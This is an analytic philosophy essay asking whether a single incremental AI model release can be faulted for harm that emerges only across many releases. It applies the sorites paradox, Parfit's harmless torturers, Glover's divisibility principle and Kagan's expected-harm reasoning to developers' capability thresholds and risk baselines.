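# Can a single AI release be faulted for harm that arises only in aggregate?

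## What the puzzle is and how it arises for AI releases

In moral philosophy, the inefficacy problem arises when many acts together do serious harm but no single act seems to affect how much harm there is, which makes it hard to say what any one person did wrong. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly using examples such as voting, pollution and overfishing. AI is a newer example, because developers release new and updated models in quick succession, often only slightly different from the last, and some of the harm people fear from AI might come from all these releases together.

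A release is a developer's act of making a new or updated model available to users. The puzzle arises when a series of releases does serious harm, but no single release makes a noticeable difference to that harm. An act that makes no difference seems blameless. If all of this is right, nobody is at fault for a harm that came entirely from people's choices. But "no noticeable difference" is a weaker claim than "no difference", and much of the philosophical dispute is about whether a difference that nobody can notice can count as no difference.

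Ordinary cases of causing harm don't have this difficulty. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) begins with a factory owner who empties poisonous waste into a stream. A girl downstream drinks the water and dies. She would have lived without the waste, so anyone who judges acts by their consequences can condemn the owner at once. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) collects cases where that verdict is harder to reach: one vote in a large election, one household's carbon emissions, one more person who gives up meat. Venkatesh thinks most people hold two intuitions that conflict in these cases. They believe that they ought to join collective efforts to make things better, and that whether they ought to do something depends greatly on what it would change.

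Some apparent cases of the puzzle rest on arguments that Venkatesh lists as plain errors of reasoning. A developer might argue that chatbots will go on giving bad advice whatever it does, but there can still be more or less of that advice. It might also argue that its own model accounts for a small share of a very big problem, but a small share can still affect a lot of people. The puzzle does not depend on either argument.

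### How developers judge a release

Since 2023, several AI companies have voluntarily published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test their most advanced models and what they will do if the models turn out to be dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models.

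Most of them centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. (Regulators can set such thresholds too.) OpenAI, for instance, has a threshold called "High" for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. This wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. It found capability thresholds in nine of them, and conditions under which the developer would halt a planned deployment in nine.

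In outline, the developer tests a model, tries to draw out everything it can do, and compares the results with the thresholds. If the model has crossed one, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again, repeating this loop until it judges the risk acceptable or gives up on the release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the loop as standard risk management and lists the places where AI developers depart from it. Two of these departures matter for a long series of releases. Developers often leave out a safety margin, the gap between the measured ability and the threshold that would allow for weak tests or for improvements after testing. They also tend to decide on each risk separately, with no stated method for adding several risks together, even within one model. Adding up risk across a series of models would be a further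 step.

### Risk compared with what?

A developer can ask how much risk a model poses in total, or how much it adds to existing risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls the total "absolute risk" and the difference from a point of comparison, or baseline, "marginal risk". Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability.

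How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. Williams and colleagues list several options: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems (a world with 2023-level technology, say), while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of safety frameworks found that developers were inconsistent about which they meant. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reads most frameworks as comparing new models with the current state of the art in AI, which may be too sweeping. In the extracts that METR reprints, OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against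 the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a baseline without generative AI, so at least two large developers use a pre-AI baseline for at least one kind of risk.

An invented example, the ten-step series, shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a developer tests eleven successive models on the same situations, in which a user describes a plan that would harm the user, and counts how often each model encourages the plan. The first model does so in 50% of the test cases, the second in 51%, and so on up to the eleventh, which does so in 60%, so each of the ten steps adds one percentage point. The test score is only a proxy for risk, which would also depend on how many people use the model and how badly the encouragement hurts them.

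Measured against its predecessor, every successor in this series is one point worse. Measured against the first model, the eleventh is ten points worse. Now suppose the developer has a rule against releasing any model more than two points worse than the baseline. If the baseline is the previous model, all ten successors pass. If it is the first model, the rule stops the series at 53%, on the third successor. The tolerance is the same both times. (Whether a test could detect a one-point change at all is a question of statistics, and with a few hundred test cases it generally could not.)

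### Whether AI harm accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, is the main statement of the idea that AI harm could build up in steps. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of damage from which civilisation could never recover. Kasirzadeh calls such a risk decisive when the catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligent system. She calls it accumulative when many smaller disruptions, for example to security, the economy or political institutions, interact and make a society less resilient, until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

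Her accumulative path to catastrophe is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured it. Accumulative harm is any harm that results from many contributions, none of which would cause it alone, so it need not be existential. The first evidence of it in AI concerns harms on a much smaller scale. Ziosi and colleagues point to early research on how AI affects education, mental health and users' judgement. They also cite the suicide of a sixteen-year-old in April 2025, after months of separate conversations in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. They observe that developers mostly test their models on short interactions, while the most severe risks develop slowly.

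This evidence suggests that harm can build up over one person's many conversations, or over many people's use of the same system, but the puzzle requires it to build up over a series of releases. That happens only if later models add to the harm that earlier ones did, which could easily not happen. A developer may notice a bad tendency and train it out of the next model, or the tendency may drift up and down without any trend. The puzzle is therefore who is at fault if some AI harm does accumulate over releases that each make no noticeable difference. Whether a particular harm accumulates this way is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between, say, flattery and help with cyberattacks.

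### Three ways of seeming to make no difference

"It made no difference" can describe quite different situations, and people who discuss collective harm often run them together.

Some contributions are imperceptible, meaning that no affected person could notice their effect. Venkatesh retells an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which ten thousand men lie in a desert in painful thirst and ten thousand people each have a pint of water to give. A cart will carry all the water out and share it equally. Each pint gives each man one ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, and a drop more or less does not seem to change how thirsty anyone feels. In the best-known harmful version, Parfit's harmless torturers each add a pain too slight for any victim to feel. An AI version would be a chatbot that becomes very slightly more flattering with each weekly update. No user could tell one week's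 model from the next, but after fifty updates many users would have stopped questioning their own worst ideas. Williams and colleagues call this kind of change a "boiling frog" effect.

In other cases, the outcome gets worse (or better) only when one more contribution crosses a threshold. Philosophers call these triggering cases. In an election, for example, one more vote decides the result only if the candidates are exactly level. People usually don't know whether their own contribution will cross the threshold, so the usual response is to calculate the expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that one of ten releases will cross a threshold and injure a thousand people, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each release then has an expected harm of a hundred injuries, although nine of the ten will injure nobody.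 Venkatesh compares this to pulling the trigger of a gun with only one chamber loaded, which is wrong even when the chamber turns out to be empty.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 illustrates a hidden line in practice. The company applied a stricter set of protections, which it calls ASL-3, while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. It explained that the evaluations are inherently difficult and take longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic had drawn this line itself to track a real one, the point at which a model gives people with a basic technical background significant help towards a weapon. A developer that cannot tell whether its model has passed the line it drew is unlikely to do better with the real one.

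Finally, an act may change nothing because somebody else would have done the same. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it can apply to acts of any size. Venkatesh takes an example from Bernard Williams, in which a chemist named George thinks nobody should develop chemical weapons but learns that if he turns down a job developing them, another scientist will do identical work. Calculating the expected harm does not help to fault George for taking the job, because his taking it makes the weapons no more likely. An AI developer faces a similar case when deciding whether to release a model that could help criminals write malicious software, after a rival has already published an equally capable open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so the rival cannot take the model back, and criminals already have access to that help.

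In practice, pre-emption is often only partial. Venkatesh notes that if you cut your emissions by a tonne, the total probably falls by less than a tonne, because others burn some of the fuel you left. Williams and colleagues point out that some AI harms grow with the number of people who use a risky model, regardless of what rivals have already released. They add that two models with different strengths may do more damage together than either could alone.

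These situations are worth distinguishing because different things would help with each. A better test might find a hidden line, but it would not help with a rival's model, which is a matter for agreements between developers or for law. When effects are too small to notice, a record of how far all the updates together have moved the model may help more than a more sensitive test of one update.

### The sorites paradox

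The puzzle comes from an ancient argument about vague words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, and the name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not, since a single grain can hardly make the difference. If two do not, three do not. Repeating this step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

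The argument has three requirements. The cases must form a series, ordered by whatever determines whether the word applies (for heaps, the number of grains). Neighbouring cases must differ so slightly that the word seems to apply to both or to neither. The word must clearly apply at one end of the series and clearly not apply at the other.

The ten-step series fits the puzzle if everyone agrees that a model which encourages harmful plans in 50% of the test cases is not too harmful to release, and that one which does so in 60% is. This agreement is assumed for the example, and a real review panel might well refuse the first model. But if we assume it, the same argument applies. The first model is not too harmful, and one point cannot make an acceptable model unacceptable, so the second is not too harmful either, and so on to the eleventh, which everyone agreed was too harmful. If a whole point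 seems too large to ignore, each step can be divided into ten, which gives a hundred steps of a tenth of a point.

A developer should be wary of relying on this argument, because it works equally well in reverse. The eleventh model is too harmful. If one point cannot make the difference, then the tenth is too harmful as well, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning would permit every model in the series and also forbid every one, so it cannot justify releasing any of them.

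Most philosophers who work on vagueness conclude that the argument contains a mistake, though they disagree about where. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover, so one of the steps is false but we cannot know which. Supervaluationists hold that "heap" has a range of acceptable sharper meanings and that nothing settles which is right. On each of those meanings some grain makes the difference, but which grain it is depends on the meaning. Both schools reject the inference from "each step looked fine" to "the last model is fine".

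That still leaves a practical difficulty, which the encyclopedia calls the "forced march". A competent speaker who is asked for a verdict on each case in the series, one at a time, has to switch from "no" to "yes" somewhere. Wherever she switches, she will have no good explanation for why she didn't do so one step earlier. A release committee that meets eleven times, to consider one model each time, is in the same position. It can avoid the difficulty by fixing a line beforehand, at 55% for example, as the law does with the voting age. Capability thresholds are lines of this sort. The exact place is somewhat arbitrary, but the committee no longer has to find a reason for stopping at one particular model.

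The bad answers can be counted even though the word "harmful" is vague here. If a million people a year bring such plans to the developer's chatbot, and the test reflects what happens to them, each one-point step means the model encourages ten thousand more people. None of them can tell that an earlier model would have answered differently, but the step has still made a difference. It is harder to say that each step makes a difference when the harm is a slow loss of confidence in one's own judgement, because there may be no separate bad answers to count.

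## Parfit's harmless torturers: blaming acts as members of a set

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover argued that a contribution too small for anyone to notice can still be wrong. In his example, a hundred bandits come upon a village where a hundred tribesmen are eating lunch. Each bandit eats one man's lunch, so each has plainly harmed somebody. The next week the bandits return, with some qualms about robbing the same people again, until they notice that every lunch consists of a hundred baked beans. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) explains that the pleasure of a single bean is too slight for anyone to detect. So this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The bandits eat as much as before and the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken anything that any villager would miss.

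Under Glover's Principle of Divisibility, if it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a detectable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm, even though my share is undetectable. The villagers lose 10,000 beans between them. Each bandit has taken a hundred, or one whole lunch, so he has done as much harm as in the first week. The principle covers only harms that come in degrees. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, contrasts these harms with cases that have a sharp line, like elections.

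The argument for the principle is thin. Spiekermann (2014) complains in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* that Glover only points to the unpalatable results of denying it. The bean example also makes the principle look easier to accept than it is, because a bean is a definite amount of food even if nobody misses it. If the victims lose comfort instead, it is less clear that a hundredth of the loss exists when nobody can feel it.

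### A thousand torturers and a thousand victims

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares two cases. In the first, the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who is already in mild pain when the day begins. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No victim can feel the effect of a single turn, but by the end all of them are in severe pain. In the second case, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every switch still turns a thousand times, so the victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers, and he thinks each of them acts very wrongly.

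The case comes from Parfit's chapter on five "mistakes in moral mathematics", two of which would excuse the torturers. The Fifth Mistake is the belief that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects on other people if none of them could notice those effects. Anyone who believes this must acquit even the torturers of the Bad Old Days, since nobody felt any single turn of a switch. The Second Mistake is the belief that, if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act are relevant, and so it ignores the effects of what people do together.

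Parfit rejects these beliefs, so he can condemn a harmless torturer in two ways. He can say that the torturer did harm a thousand people, each by an amount too small to feel. Or he can say that the torturer's act was one of a set of acts that together did great harm, even if it did none by itself.

Parfit does not assign each person an equal share of the total, because he thinks that method gives wrong answers in other cases. Suppose that four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Four are ready to go, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other lives alone. If all five save the miners, each one's share is twenty lives, so the equal-share method implies that the fifth should join. But the four could have saved the miners without the fifth, so ten people would die needlessly. Parfit therefore measures an act's effect by what would have happened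 without it. The two methods agree about the bandits, since without any one of them the villagers would have had a hundred more beans. But it is not obvious that removing one of the torturers would change anything that matters.

### Whether pain can get worse without anyone noticing

To argue that pain can change unnoticed, Parfit works out what would follow if it could not. He uses the example of the thirsty men and the water cart, here with a thousand men and a thousand pints. Suppose the cart already holds a hundred pints, which gives each man a tenth of a pint, and nobody could notice the effect of one more. If pain cannot change unnoticed, each man's thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to a thousand. If "at least as bad as" is also transitive, meaning that it carries over from step to step, then a man who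 drinks a whole pint suffers at least as much from thirst as he would have after a tenth of a pint. This is absurd, so one of the two assumptions must be false.

Parfit keeps transitivity and accepts that pain can change without the sufferer noticing. A pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop, and people can be slightly wrong about how strongly they want something. We can then count pain much as Glover counted beans. Each harmless torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, and on average these additions total as much suffering as one torturer inflicted on one victim in the Bad Old Days.

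Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with Parfit that we must not ignore imperceptible effects, but thinks he defends this conclusion badly. She objects to three of his arguments. The first is that people can be mistaken about their own pain. She replies that if people can be mistaken about which of two pains is worse, nobody understands the phrase "at least as bad as" well enough to know that it is transitive. The second appeals to the total effect of each act. She replies that this presupposes an easy way to assign responsibility for individual acts, which rarely exists. The third is that accepting imperceptible harms makes it simple to explain what the torturers do wrong. She thinks this explanation is simple only because Parfit stipulates who caused what, treats pain as the only harm, and leaves out risk.

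Her doubt about transitivity is probably answerable. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore, whom Spiekermann discusses, suggest comparing each setting of a machine with many very different settings and recording how often the victim reports more or less pain. This would give some evidence of small differences that the victim misses when comparing neighbouring settings. The complaint about tracing causes is harder to dismiss. Shrader-Frechette describes a Michigan case over the drug diethylstilbestrol in which nobody could establish whose product had injured which victim. The court combined the claims and charged each manufacturer according to its share of the Michigan market. This remedy roughly applies Glover's principle, and the court needed it because it lacked the facts that are given in Parfit's stories.

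She would rather count an increase in risk as itself a harm. An electric jolt the victim does not feel may still bring him closer to the point where the next one hurts. Engineers already reason this way about radiation, and estimate the effect of one rad (a unit of dose) at about 0.0002 cancers. The proposal is close to calculating expected harm, and an advantage is that people can measure many such effects even when the victim feels nothing.

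Some effects are too small for investigators to find. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, recounts Sven Ove Hansson's example of a company that dumps toxic waste. Laboratory evidence suggests that the waste raises the rate of a common cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent, but no survey could confirm this because the increase is within normal variation. The company had treated the chemical before dumping it. Untreated, it would have caused the same number of cases of a very rare cancer, which everyone could have traced to the waste. The treatment hides the harm but hardly makes the dumping less wrong. The same applies to a model update whose effect is too small for its developer's tests to detect. Failing to find harm is then weak evidence that there is none, and other evidence, such as what the developer changed in training, may count for more.

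### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

Parfit's other way of blaming the torturers starts from a case without imperceptible effects. X and Y shoot me at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed me. My death is overdetermined, because I would still have died if one of them had not fired. Someone who judged each act only by the difference it made would have to conclude that neither murderer did anything wrong. Parfit says instead that an act which harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

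Parfit then needs a rule for who belongs to the set, since the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. His rule picks out the smallest group such that the victim would not have been harmed if they had all acted differently, which excludes Astaire.

It also deals with a case that looks similar. X tricks me into drinking a poison that will kill me painfully within minutes. Y can save a third person's life by doing something that will kill me immediately and painlessly as a side effect. He does it because he knows I am already dying. If X had not poisoned me, Y would not have acted, and I would have lived. X alone is therefore the "group" that harms me, and Y does right.

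Parfit adds conditions for the torturers. The victims must suffer if enough people press their buttons, and suffer most if everyone does. Each torturer must know this and believe that enough of the others will press. If these conditions hold, each torturer acts wrongly, whether or not his own press hurts anybody.

Parfit calls this approach less controversial, but in the book he prefers to judge single acts, because of a further case. One morning only one torturer turns up. Each victim is already in pain from natural causes, as much as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. The torturer presses his button once, with the same effect as a five hundred and first turn. He belongs to no group, so the set principle does not imply that he acts wrongly. Parfit thinks he still does, since it should not matter whether the rest of the pain comes from other people or from nature. Petersson reports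 that two years after the book, in a reply to critics, Parfit came to prefer the explanation in terms of sets.

The set principle has trouble with the case it was meant to solve. It requires that the victims suffer most when all thousand torturers press. If a difference that nobody notices is no difference, 999 presses cause as much suffering as a thousand, and the condition fails. Parfit mentions this objection and sets it aside as an instance of the sorites paradox. But his remarks about the water cart strengthen the objection. He says that a group of helpers is too large if it would do just as much good with one member fewer, and that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is already too large. If the same test applies to harm, any large group of torturers is too large, because it would do just as much harm with one member fewer. Spiekermann notes that Bart Gruzalski and Michael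 Otsuka both found this inconsistency. The principle seems to work well for bullets, each of which is deadly by itself, but to work for button presses only if we also accept that pain can get worse unnoticed.

### What puts an act in the set

Frank Jackson objected that the Second Mistake is a truism rather than a mistake, because the effects of an act can only be the effects of that particular act. Ben Eggleston agrees that this is true of Parfit's wording but thinks Parfit is right in substance. He adds that Parfit must then accept that merely taking part can make an act wrong, which Eggleston finds inconsistent with Parfit's refusal to divide credit and blame into shares.

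Petersson, who reports this exchange, thinks both men overlook that an act can be causally connected to a harm without making the difference to whether it happens. X's bullet starts a process that will kill me unless something else does so first. This effect of X's own act can make the act wrong without any appeal to mere participation. Petersson also doubts that the pair of shots passes Parfit's own test for harming someone, because if they had not both occurred, one of the shooters might still have fired and killed me.

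Sensibly, this reading does not make a company blameworthy just because it sold chatbots during the years when users lost confidence in their own judgement. Somebody has to show that its own models contributed to that loss. Petersson says much the same about the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland. A fishing crew is among those responsible because its catch helped to deplete the stock, even though the cod would perhaps have vanished just as fast without that crew. Belonging to the fishermen's union would not be enough to make a crew responsible.

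Parfit's smallest-group rule can also pick out the wrong people. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, imagines three chemicals, each harmless alone, which react in a lake to form a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third. The twenty are the smallest group who could have prevented the deaths, so under the rule only they did wrong, although the other seventy contributed in much the same way. Kahn finds this unfair. She also finds the rule unreliable for preventing harm, because the six people die if even one of the twenty ignores it.

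### Duties to act with others

Spiekermann tries to keep the idea of acting together without the smallest-group rule. He assumes that a victim can never feel one extra press but can always feel two. Each press then belongs to many pairs that the victim would feel. A torturer who presses adds to the expected harm, in Spiekermann's extended sense, if it is uncertain whether the other torturer in such a pair will press. The same applies to larger groups when it takes more presses for the victim to feel a difference. If everyone else's choice is already fixed, no group meets this condition. Spiekermann's intuition is that if the torturers press in turn and 999 have already pressed, the last one does nothing wrong. Parfit's view of the lone torturer suggests the opposite. Spiekermann presents his account as a sketch and admits that it stretches the usual idea of what an act's consequences are.

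Kahn considers what people should do before the harm occurs. She calls a harm "essentially aggregative" when it comes from many uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the wrongs we can attribute to each act. Her examples include climate change, gentrification and risk in financial markets. She thinks governments are best placed to prevent such harm because they can assign different tasks to different people and spread the burdens fairly, and because citizens are more willing to comply when they expect others to do so. Where no government has acted, she thinks individuals have a duty to work towards an authority that can. They also have a short-term duty, when serious harm is close but not yet certain, to avoid the kinds of acts that may help to cause it, even if one person's restraint would change nothing.

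### Releases compared with button presses

One developer's series of updates is more like the Bad Old Days than like the harmless torturers. A man who turns the same victim's switch a thousand times is responsible for the total harm, and we don't need a theory of groups to explain why. Likewise, the developer in the ten-step series makes all ten changes, so it is responsible for the ten-point rise even if each step was too small to notice. Spiekermann suggests treating a motorist's emissions the same way, by judging a whole year's driving instead of one short trip. We can therefore blame the developer for the series, but we still don't know at which release it should have stopped.

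The harmless torturers are a better model when several companies each make their chatbots slightly more flattering and people use more than one of them. But there are far fewer companies than torturers. If we count only the dozen or so that publish safety frameworks, one company's contribution may well be large enough to notice over a year, and we can then blame that company in the ordinary way. A dozen companies can also talk to each other and watch what the others do, so the duty to set up a common authority demands less of them than of millions of motorists.

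Unlike the torturers, who all press at once, developers release models one after another. A developer that compares itself to Spiekermann's last torturer, and says that earlier releases have already determined the outcome, has a reasonable excuse only if those releases are fixed and no more are coming. Usually more are coming, so almost any release could still combine with later ones to do noticeable harm. Some earlier releases can also be reversed. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can go back to last month's model, though nobody can recall an open-weight one. And a new model often replaces its predecessor, in which case the harm depends on how bad the current model is, not on how many releases there have been.

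Harm from AI releases is sometimes overdetermined. Suppose two developers publish open-weight models in the same week, and either model would let criminals write the same malicious software. Neither release makes a difference given the other, but on Parfit's view both developers act wrongly, like the two gunmen. A developer that publishes a year after its rival may claim to be more like the man who acted only because the victim was already dying. That comparison holds only if its model adds nothing to the harm and does some real good, and if the developer would have held back had its rival done so.

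Developers know much less than Parfit's torturers, who each know what their button does and who else is pressing. Developers can study a rival's model once it is out, but they cannot see the rival's next one, and they may not have noticed a bad tendency in their own. Under Parfit's principle, people are to blame only if they know the facts and expect enough others to join in, so it would excuse many developers and give them a reason not to investigate. Shrader-Frechette describes how institutions exploit this kind of gap. American nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout between 1951 and 1962. The government disclaimed responsibility for the effects of single exposures, on the grounds that the many other exposures needed for perceptible harm had not occurred. By the time she wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten of the men. A developer that could have found out the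 combined effect of its updates should not be excused because it didn't know.

Finally, pressing the torture button does nobody any good, whereas a new model may write better code or give better medical answers than the last one. Parfit's commuters are a closer match. Each saves some time by driving to work instead of taking the bus, but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total. Parfit thinks that driving is wrong if the driver saves less time than everyone else loses, even though nobody minds losing two seconds. A developer could likewise add up a release's small benefits and small harms over all its users. It should count only the benefits that depend on the harmful change, so better coding does not excuse extra flattery if the developer could have released the coding improvement without it.

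## Kagan's argument that some step must make the difference

Parfit could blame a single torturer only by appealing to the group the torturer acted with, or by accepting that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Kagan thinks consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, need neither. He claims that in every such case at least one contribution makes a difference that people can feel or observe. Nobody knows which contribution it will be, so each contributor risks making that difference, and consequentialists can condemn them for taking the risk.

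### Buying a chicken

Kagan's main example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a butcher. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the shopper enjoys the meal. The butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens only after he has sold 25, so most purchases seem to have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises.

Kagan imagines a light over the counter that turns from green to yellow when the butcher has sold 24 chickens. A shopper who saw the yellow light would know that buying one more would lead to the suffering of another 25, while buying one under the green light would be harmless. Real shops have no such light. As far as each shopper knows, she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected harm of her purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering. The expected harm is the same for any order size, because if the butcher reorders T chickens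 after every T sales, it is 1/T × T, or one.

In general, suppose n people act, one of their acts triggers a harm of size B, and the acts bring a total benefit of g, to which each act contributes equally. Each act then has a benefit of g/n and an expected harm of B/n, so its expected value is (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the total harm is greater than the total benefit.

B/n equals the equal share that Glover would assign to each bandit, but Glover's share is a portion of the harm that actually happened. B/n is expected harm, which depends on what the person knew when she acted. Kagan accepts that consequentialists would have no objection to a purchase if the shopper somehow knew it would not trigger an order. He also accepts that most of the purchases his formula condemns will in fact harm no chicken, so he avoids calling them "wrong" and says only that people should not make them.

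Kagan then corrects the story about the light. Suppose shoppers buy 67 chickens in one day. The fiftieth purchase triggers the second crate, but if that shopper had bought nothing, the next one would have triggered it instead. So no single purchase made a difference that day. If the total had been exactly 50, every purchase would have made a difference, because any one shopper could have kept the total at 49 by not buying. A purchase therefore makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, regardless of the shopper's place in the queue. The chance of that is again 1 in 25, so the expected harm is still one chicken.

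### The expected harm of ten releases

In the ten-step series, every release does some harm by adding bad answers. The series is a triggering case only if a further harm starts at one particular step. Suppose that crisis services can cope with the extra callers until the rate at which the model encourages harmful plans reaches some unknown threshold, and then have to start turning people away. Suppose also that the resulting harm, H, begins at exactly one of the ten releases.

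If the line is equally likely to be at any of the ten steps, each release has an expected harm of H/10, or 100 injuries if H is a thousand. Now suppose the developer has good evidence that the crisis services have plenty of spare capacity, and so thinks there is a 95% chance that the line is at the ninth or tenth step, with the two equally likely. Each of those two releases has an expected harm of 0.475H, or 475 injuries. The other 5% is spread evenly over the first eight releases, giving each about 0.006H, or six injuries. Under this formula, the early releases bear almost no fault and the late ones bear much more, although all ten make the same one-point change.

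The expected harm of each release also changes as the series goes on. If, as before, all ten releases start out equally likely to trigger H, and the first eight don't trigger it, then either the ninth or the tenth will. The ninth therefore has an expected harm of H/2, and if it doesn't trigger H, the tenth has an expected harm of H. A clean record would then be a reason for more caution about the next release. This depends on the developer being sure that one of the ten releases will trigger H, and on H appearing before the next release. If the harm takes years to appear, the developer learns very little from eight releases without visible harm.

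Kagan's correction about the queue weakens the excuse for early releases. The figures above measure the chance that H begins when a given model comes out. But suppose the developer is going to make the other nine changes whatever it decides about this one. Leaving out any one change, whether the first or the last, means that the final model encourages 59% of the plans instead of 60%. Apart from any delay, this prevents H only if the line is at the tenth step, which has a probability of 0.475 in the second version. The first change therefore has an expected harm of 0.475H, just like the last. (The ten figures now add up to more than H, because the harm depends on each of the ten changes, as the second crate depends on each of exactly fifty shoppers.)

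An early release is nearly blameless only if the developer is free to stop releasing models later. If the developer has already promised customers the next nine models, or if each model builds on the last in a way that is hard to undo, the first release deserves much the same scrutiny as the tenth.

### Buffers between an act and its effect

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues that people often know too much for Kagan's 1 in T to be the right probability. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour buys the rest and burns them in his stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 5,000 more the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, buying one shirt should have a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000,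 for an expected effect of one extra shirt. But sales have stayed at least 2,000 below that threshold for years. The chance that this month's total will be exactly 18,001 is far smaller than 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks the meat trade works in a similar way. Wholesalers and supermarkets always have some meat left over, which they sell for pet food or animal feed, and this slack can absorb one customer's decision before it affects a farm. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mainly on their land, money and feed costs, and less on small changes in the price of beef. When conditions get worse, many feed their cattle less. These buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. Budolfson compares them to a steady lead in an election, which makes an exact tie extremely unlikely. He thinks the probability of triggering a harm depends mostly on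 how far the current total is from the threshold, and that people often have evidence about this distance.

Budolfson's critics mostly accept what he says about the T-shirts, but deny that ordinary shoppers are in the same position. Richard Yetter Chappell (2020), in the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, points out that buffers justify Budolfson's confidence only if total consumption is stable or easy to predict. It may be neither, for instance when campaigners are persuading people to eat less meat. McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, add that knowing there are buffers does not tell a shopper whether she is near a threshold.

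Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, explains that a buffer moves the thresholds, usually further apart, but does not remove them. A shopper is then less likely to trigger a change, but the change will usually be bigger if she does. To conclude that her purchase has almost no expected effect, she would need to know roughly where the new thresholds are and how much everyone else will buy. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds. He also thinks Budolfson considers too short a period. A rancher may raise as many cattle as he can afford this year whatever happens to the price of beef, but lower profits leave him with less to spend next year and may persuade him to switch to sheep.

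Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) reply in *Counting Your Chickens* that the expected effects of purchases, taken one after another, must add up to their total expected effect. They cite an estimate which implies that a million extra purchases lead farmers to raise about 760,000 extra chickens, so the expected effects of those purchases cannot all be far below 0.76 of a chicken. A shopper may have reason to think that her own purchase is unusually unlikely to matter, perhaps because she works in the shop and knows how it orders, but this can't be true of every purchase.

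The same arithmetic applies to releases. If ten releases take the world from no harm to H, their effects average H/10, and no buffer can make all ten negligible. However, a developer usually knows more about its position than a shopper does, because it has tested its models and knows how much it has changed them. If its latest model is a long way from any plausible line, it is in much the same position as Richard's customers, and Budolfson's objection works in its favour. This is unlikely to last if the models keep getting worse. Richard's sales stay within the same range every month, while the ten-step series gets one point closer to the line with every release. A safety margin can excuse early releases in a series like this, but each release reduces the margin.

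### What a developer would need to know

To use the formula, a developer must estimate how bad the harm would be and how likely the line is to be at each step. It also has to know how far its current model has moved, and what it and its rivals will release next. The developer controls some of this, but usually not the location of the line, which may be very hard to estimate. Nobody has a record, comparable to a butcher's order book, of when users stop questioning a chatbot's advice.

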